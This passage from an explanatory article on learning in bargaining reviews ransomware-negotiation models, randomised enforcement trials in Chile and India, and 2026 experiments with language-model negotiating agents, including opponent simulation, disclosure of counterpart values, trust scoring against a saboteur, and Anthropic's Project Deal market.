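In the model, whether the victim pays also depends on the gang's reputation. If the gang has no reputation to protect, it will not return the files, so the victim refuses to pay and the gang destroys the files. If its reputation is valuable enough, the victim pays any agreed ransom that is less than both the value of her data and the amount she can afford. Zhang and colleagues assume in their bargaining analysis that the gang always decrypts the files immediately after payment.

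In practice, neither side knows the other's limit, and haggling to find it out prolongs the outage. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which each side enters its limit into an encrypted computation, which sets the ransom without revealing either number. A gang would learn nothing from a failed negotiation about how much the victim values her data, though it could still learn from the ransoms that victims agreed to pay. Under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, such a protocol could not complete every deal that would benefit both sides.

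### Learning or something else?

Randomisation makes it unlikely that the season, the weather or the character of a market explains why unpredictable inspections worked better in Chile. It provides weaker evidence of exactly what vendors learned. The same vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays where she had not met an inspector, as one would expect if she had learned the schedule. But the fisheries service chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for logistical reasons, so the markets it visited may have differed from the others in other ways.

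The Indian trial is better at identifying avoidance, because it compares the same kind of road under different overall schedules. However, only about 63 per cent of the scheduled checkpoints took place. If police were more likely to turn up where drunk driving was worse, a simple comparison of the checks they carried out would be misleading. To reduce this problem, Duflo and colleagues based their estimates of drivers' beliefs on the randomly assigned schedule. Traffic counts are harder to interpret. Traffic past the checkpoint sites fell by 28 per cent, but only 2 or 3 per cent of drivers were drunk, so many sober drivers must have been avoiding the delay. Banerjee (2017) registered the trial only after the fieldwork had ended, so the registration does not show which comparisons the researchers planned in advance.

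The ransomware data cannot separate learning from other causes. The average payment rose sixfold between Fox-IT's two sets of negotiations. Gangs may have become better at judging what victims would pay, but the group behind the second set also targeted large, profitable companies, which would have raised the average even without any learning. A better test would be whether one gang's first demands to similar firms moved closer over time to what those firms finally paid. It would also have to include the firms that refused to pay.

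## Experiments with AI negotiating agents

Learning is easier to separate from other causes of strategy change when both negotiators are AI agents, because researchers can run the same negotiation hundreds of times, keep every message and change one thing at a time. The agents in these experiments are language models, which write their offers and arguments in ordinary language.

An agent's behaviour depends on its model (the trained program), its instructions and its context. The instructions tell it whom it represents and how to bargain. The context is whatever else it can read while it negotiates, such as a record of earlier deals. So what a wholesaler has learned about a shop's buying agent can go out of date when the agent reads the results of new deals, or when the shop rewrites the agent's instructions or switches to another model.

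### Twenty negotiations with the same opponent

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two agents haggle over the price of an item in 20 successive negotiations. The seller could make the item for 43 and the buyer could spend up to 63, so they had a surplus of 20 to divide, but neither knew the other's limit. Each negotiation lasted at most ten turns, and both agents got nothing if they failed to agree. Before each new negotiation, an agent saw the earlier prices and its own earlier earnings, and was told to reflect on them and do better.

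Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of seven bargaining styles, such as cunning, fair-minded and tit-for-tat, with both agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. No style did best against all the others. In most cases, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

They also prove that no strategy can be best against every opponent. For any strategy, there is some message the agent almost never opens with. An opponent who accepts only offers that come with that message will almost never trade with the agent, although anyone who knew the message could take the whole surplus. Real opponents are less arbitrary, but the best strategy still depends on the opponent.

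The agents may have learned even though their earnings stayed flat. Once a pair reaches a deal every time, one agent can earn more only if the other earns less, so two agents that learned equally well could both earn the same as before. Liu and colleagues next improved only one of the two agents, which is a better test.

### Simulating the opponent's replies

Their method is based on fictitious play, which relies on a count of the opponent's past moves. Counting does not work for negotiations in ordinary language, because the same message hardly ever recurs. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the count with a second language model, called the opponent model. Whenever it is the agent's turn, the method works as follows:

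1. The agent reads the record of earlier negotiations and summarises what happened.
2. It thinks of five strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. The opponent model reads the same record, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. If it is unsure how the opponent would reply, it assumes a reply that favours the agent.
4. For each draft, the agent and the opponent model play out the rest of the negotiation.
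5. The agent sends the draft that led to the highest simulated earnings.

Suppose a seller has always come down to 50 after two refusals. An opponent model that has learned this pattern will also come down to 50 in the simulations, so a draft that refuses 55 will do better than one that accepts it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with three other models against an opponent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested a simpler method, in which the agent drafts several messages and a language model that has read the record picks one without simulating any replies. The table shows how much each method raised a model's reward compared with the same model without help. The stated margins range from 1.5 to 3.1.

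| | Buyer: drafts only | Buyer: with simulated replies | Seller: drafts only | Seller: with simulated replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | +4.1 | +10.0 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | −1.8 | +4.8 | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation clearly helped Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as buyers. As a seller, Qwen3 got nearly all of its improvement from writing several drafts and choosing among them. Letting a model reason for longer before replying helped less reliably, and it slightly lowered Qwen3's reward as a buyer.

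As the record grew, the opponent model agreed more often with the real opponent about which draft would earn the most, which is direct evidence that the model learned. The method still worked when the opponent's cost or budget changed at random before each negotiation, so the agent had learned more than a single price.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that learned this way by simulating replies to four drafts used about 11 times as much text as a plain agent. One that simulated replies to ten drafts used about 29 times as much but earned hardly anything extra.

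### What an average leaves out

The opponent model imitates the opponent's average behaviour over the whole record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the opponent as if its behaviour never changed. They argue that the method can still handle an opponent that changes, because fictitious play with added random noise is a no-regret algorithm. But their proof covers games with a fixed list of moves. The version for language models replaces the count of past moves with a model's judgement, and relies on the randomness in the models' replies instead of adding noise.

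A learner that relied on averages could be very slow to detect a change. Suppose a buyer accepts 58 in 15 negotiations and then refuses to pay more than 48. A seller who only counts past acceptances and refusals will put the chance that he accepts 58 at 94 per cent after one refusal and 75 per cent after five. Asking 58 gains her 15 if he accepts, while asking 48 gains her 5 for certain, so she keeps asking 58 until she thinks the chance is below one third, which takes more than 30 refusals. A language model given the same record in order may detect the change much sooner, since the order shows that all the refusals are recent.

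The buyer in this example also loses from the delay. In other games, a counterpart can profit by giving such a learner a misleading record and then switching, as the optimizer does halfway through the three-column game. This might work against Liu and colleagues' agent, but that is only an inference. The agent's opponents remembered earlier negotiations, and some used other published methods of adapting, but none had instructions to establish a pattern and then break it.

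### Agents that know what the counterpart wants

An agent that has learned a counterpart's preferences still has to use them. To test this step separately, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents the information directly. Two agents based on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents saw a list of the terms that mattered most to the other side.

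A good negotiator can use such a list to trade things that matter little to her for things that matter a lot. If the buyer badly wants a luxury interior and the seller hardly cares about it, the seller can offer it in return for a higher price.

The table shows results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal. Each row is the average of 100 negotiations.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
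|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. If the negotiations were independent, the buyer's improvement is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors. If these averages cover only completed deals, as in the paper's second experiment, the buyer's improvement also needs a correction for the extra failures. With every failure counted as 0, giving the list to the seller alone barely changes the buyer's average (0.56 instead of 0.57) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31, so the list did not help the seller under either count.

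The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read the agents' written reasoning and compare it with the counterpart's real priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy. Informed sellers took longer to identify the buyer's priorities, but they also did better than sellers without the list.

The sellers then gave the buyers what they wanted and got little in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as interiors or warranties, the buyer got his choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior did not get a better price for it. Their final price was, on average, within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

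The final price was much more closely related to the first price either agent mentioned than to how much the two sides cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues did not set the opening prices at random, so this does not prove that the opening price determined the final one. But it suggests that a counterpart could influence these agents with less effort by opening with an extreme price than by misrepresenting its preferences over many deals.

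Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, deals became no more efficient, and the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent, though a rise of that size could be due to chance. One agent's sensible exchange often did not fit with the other's. A language model can easily write down a trade, but agreeing on one takes several turns in which each concession depends on the last.

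### Agents that exploit what they know

More recent models can be much better at exploiting information about a counterpart, sometimes to the point that the two sides end up with less in total. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), mostly in single games between two copies of the same model. In one game, two agents with different stocks of two goods negotiate a swap. Each agent knows which good the other prefers under coarse disclosure, and exactly how much the other values each good under full disclosure.

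Full disclosure reduced the total gain of two GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum. To find a swap that benefits both sides, an agent needs to know only which good the other side prefers. If it also knows the exact values, it can work out how little the other side would accept. There is no money in this game, so an agent can shift the gains towards itself only by changing how many units each side hands over, which often reduces the total. Suppose the current offer would give each agent a gain of 6, and the second agent counters with an offer that would give itself 8 and the first agent 2. The second agent would gain 2 more, but the total would fall from 12 to 10.

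Erdogan and colleagues call such counteroffers extractive. In markets where the second agent had the most room to make them, GPT-6 Sol agents averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with coarse disclosure and 1.50 with full disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 per cent.

Some models did better with full disclosure. Two Claude Sonnet 5 agents raised their total from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum by finding better swaps. When there were ten goods instead of two, full disclosure raised the total for nine of the ten models. Disclosing exact values is more useful when good swaps are hard to find and more likely to do harm when the agents could have found a good swap without it.

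### Who gains when both limits are known

In a second game, Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price. With coarse disclosure, both agents knew only whether a profitable trade was possible. With full disclosure, they knew both the buyer's value and the seller's cost. The negotiation lasted two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or refuse.

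A negotiation with two messages is an ultimatum game. When a GPT-5.1 seller made the offer, full disclosure raised the seller's share of the surplus from 68.8 to 97.3 per cent. When the buyer made the offer, full disclosure reduced the seller's share from 27.4 to 0.4 per cent. Unlike many people in that game, these agents behaved almost exactly as the theory of self-interested players predicts.

In theory, allowing more messages should make no difference. The agent that starts also makes the last offer, and since waiting carries no penalty, it can hold out until then and demand almost everything. Grok 4.7 came fairly close to this even with six messages. Its sellers got 98.7 per cent of the surplus when they started and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5 and 32.6 per cent respectively.

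GPT-5.1 agents held out more often when they knew both limits. They used the last possible offer in 56.7 per cent of six-message negotiations with full disclosure, compared with 16.7 per cent with coarse disclosure. In about three-quarters of the last offers with full disclosure, they demanded a larger share than before. A counterpart who judged them by their earlier offers would therefore have expected too good a deal, even if the agents' strategy never changed.

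In further tests, Erdogan and colleagues gave exact information to only one agent. If that agent moved second, which was a weak position, it could still end up with less than its uninformed counterpart.

Full disclosure can also prevent trades that both sides want. Erdogan and colleagues tested an auction in which three buyers and three sellers simultaneously named their final prices. Under full disclosure, the total gain fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent for Grok 4.7. Two parties could fail in the same way. A seller who knows that the buyer values an item at 10 may ask 8, while the buyer, knowing that it costs her nothing, may bid 3. The trade then fails because each side expects the other to give way, even though neither has the private information that causes lost trades in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

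The experimenters gave all of these agents their counterpart's values. An agent that had to infer those values from a record of earlier deals would know them less precisely, and the counterpart could distort the record. The results therefore show how much an agent may lose if its counterpart knows its values, but they do not show that an AI agent would try to hide them.

### Changing the instructions

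Erdogan and colleagues kept the agents' instructions fixed and varied the information. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, also kept the information fixed and varied the instructions. In their experiment, the same five parties negotiate 20 deals in a row, and each deal needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents give every other party a trust score between 0 and 1, and they carry only these scores into the next one.

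Sarker and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to score other agents. In the first, the agent counts good and bad behaviour, and a standard formula turns the counts into a score. In the second, it follows a fixed list of criteria, and in the third, it chooses its own criteria. Most of the results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. With every method, honest agents in the main setting gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of cases by the fifth negotiation.

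Despite this, the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Sarker and colleagues then added advice on how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing and voting. To separate the effect of the advice from any improvement in the scores, they also gave advised agents the scores that other agents had formed without advice. The table shows how often groups of Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached a deal when there was only one tough bargainer among the honest parties. Without any scores, they reached one 45.5 per cent of the time.

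| How agents scored trust | Scores, no advice | The same scores, with advice | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With the same scores, adding the advice raised the deal rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the agents already had useful information that they were not using. But the advice worked well only with real information. Agents that received the advice with random scores reached a deal 55.5 per cent of the time, not reliably better than with no scores.

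These gains depend on the model and the setting. With two tough bargainers among the honest parties, giving Grok 4.1 Fast advice on the same scores raised its rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur most accurately when it used its own criteria, but the advice made little difference to it. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on these two models partly because others left little room for improvement. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached a deal over 95 per cent of the time without any scores.

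Four votes were enough to pass a deal, so the saboteur could not block one alone, but honest agents often cast the extra no vote it needed. Some trusted the proposer but still rejected an acceptable deal because they hoped for a better one. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did. Identifying an unreliable party can therefore make a deal less likely if the others overestimate that party's power.

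The saboteur had the same aim in all 20 negotiations, so the experiment does not show how the scores would change if a party changed its behaviour, but the scoring rules allow an estimate. Suppose a party behaves perfectly for ten negotiations and then obstructs every one after that. If each negotiation counts as one observation, the formula still gives it a score above 0.5 after four bad negotiations. The updating rule that Sarker and colleagues used for the other two methods gives more weight to recent behaviour, so its score would fall below 0.5 after two. However, a party can also recover its reputation faster under a rule that favours recent behaviour.

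### Changing the model

Anthropic has built miniature markets, including Project Deal and Project Swap, to see what happens when AI agents trade for people. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that ran for a week in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

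Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the assignment was random, differences in people's belongings or instructions are unlikely to explain the results.

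People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the market's median price of $12. Opus once sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two groups of deals may have involved different items. The $2.45 estimate is more reliable because it adjusts for those differences.

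People with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

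Project Deal provides weaker evidence about instructions. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more. But they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and once Anthropic controlled for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between models. The instructions also concerned bargaining style, whereas the advice that worked for Grok 4.1 Fast explained how to use specific information. Telling an agent to be tough may be too vague to change how it bargains.

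Every agent in Project Deal kept the same model for the whole week, so the experiment shows that the choice of model affects the price, but it does not show how a counterpart copes when an agent it knows gets a new model. None of the other experiments described here replaced a model, or instructed an agent to change its behaviour, partway through a series of deals with the same counterpart. To test this, researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' series of 20 negotiations and, in half of them, replace the buyer's model after the tenth negotiation without telling the seller. They could then compare the seller's earnings in the last ten negotiations with and without the replacement, and check the transcripts for how soon the seller noticed.

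Judging by Project Deal's prices, a wholesaler might need quite a few deals to detect that a shop has changed its buying agent. Suppose the shop replaces a Haiku agent with an Opus one and pays $2.45 less on average as a result, while other causes make prices vary with a standard deviation of $5. If the wholesaler already knew the old average well, she would need about 17 deals after the change before the difference reached two standard errors.
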